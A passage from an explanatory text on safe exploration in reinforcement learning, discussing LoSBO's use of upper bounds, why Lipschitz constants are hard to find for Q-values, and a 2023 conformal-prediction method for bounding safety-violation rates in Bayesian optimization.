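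In principle, LoSBO's separation of roles would help here, because an agent could use a network's upper bounds to decide what to try and base its filter on firmer knowledge. The thresholded rule already does half of this, since an error in the upper bounds can't cause it to admit an action. However, a Lipschitz constant is hard to find for Q-values. Two cars may steer almost identically, but if one clears a tire by a centimetre and the other hits it, their long-run rewards can be very different. For discrete actions, such as the buttons in an Atari game, it isn't even clear how to measure the distance between them.

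*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) guarantees a limit on the rate of safety violations without assumptions about the shape of the safety function. The designer sets this limit, which must be above zero, and the algorithm adjusts its caution after feedback on whether each attempt was safe. At 5%, the designer would have to accept up to about ten violations in 200 trials, which might be reasonable for a robot that can fall without breaking but not for a drone. The method needs feedback from actual attempts, so it could correct a network's bounds during online fine-tuning but could not certify an untried action from a fixed dataset.
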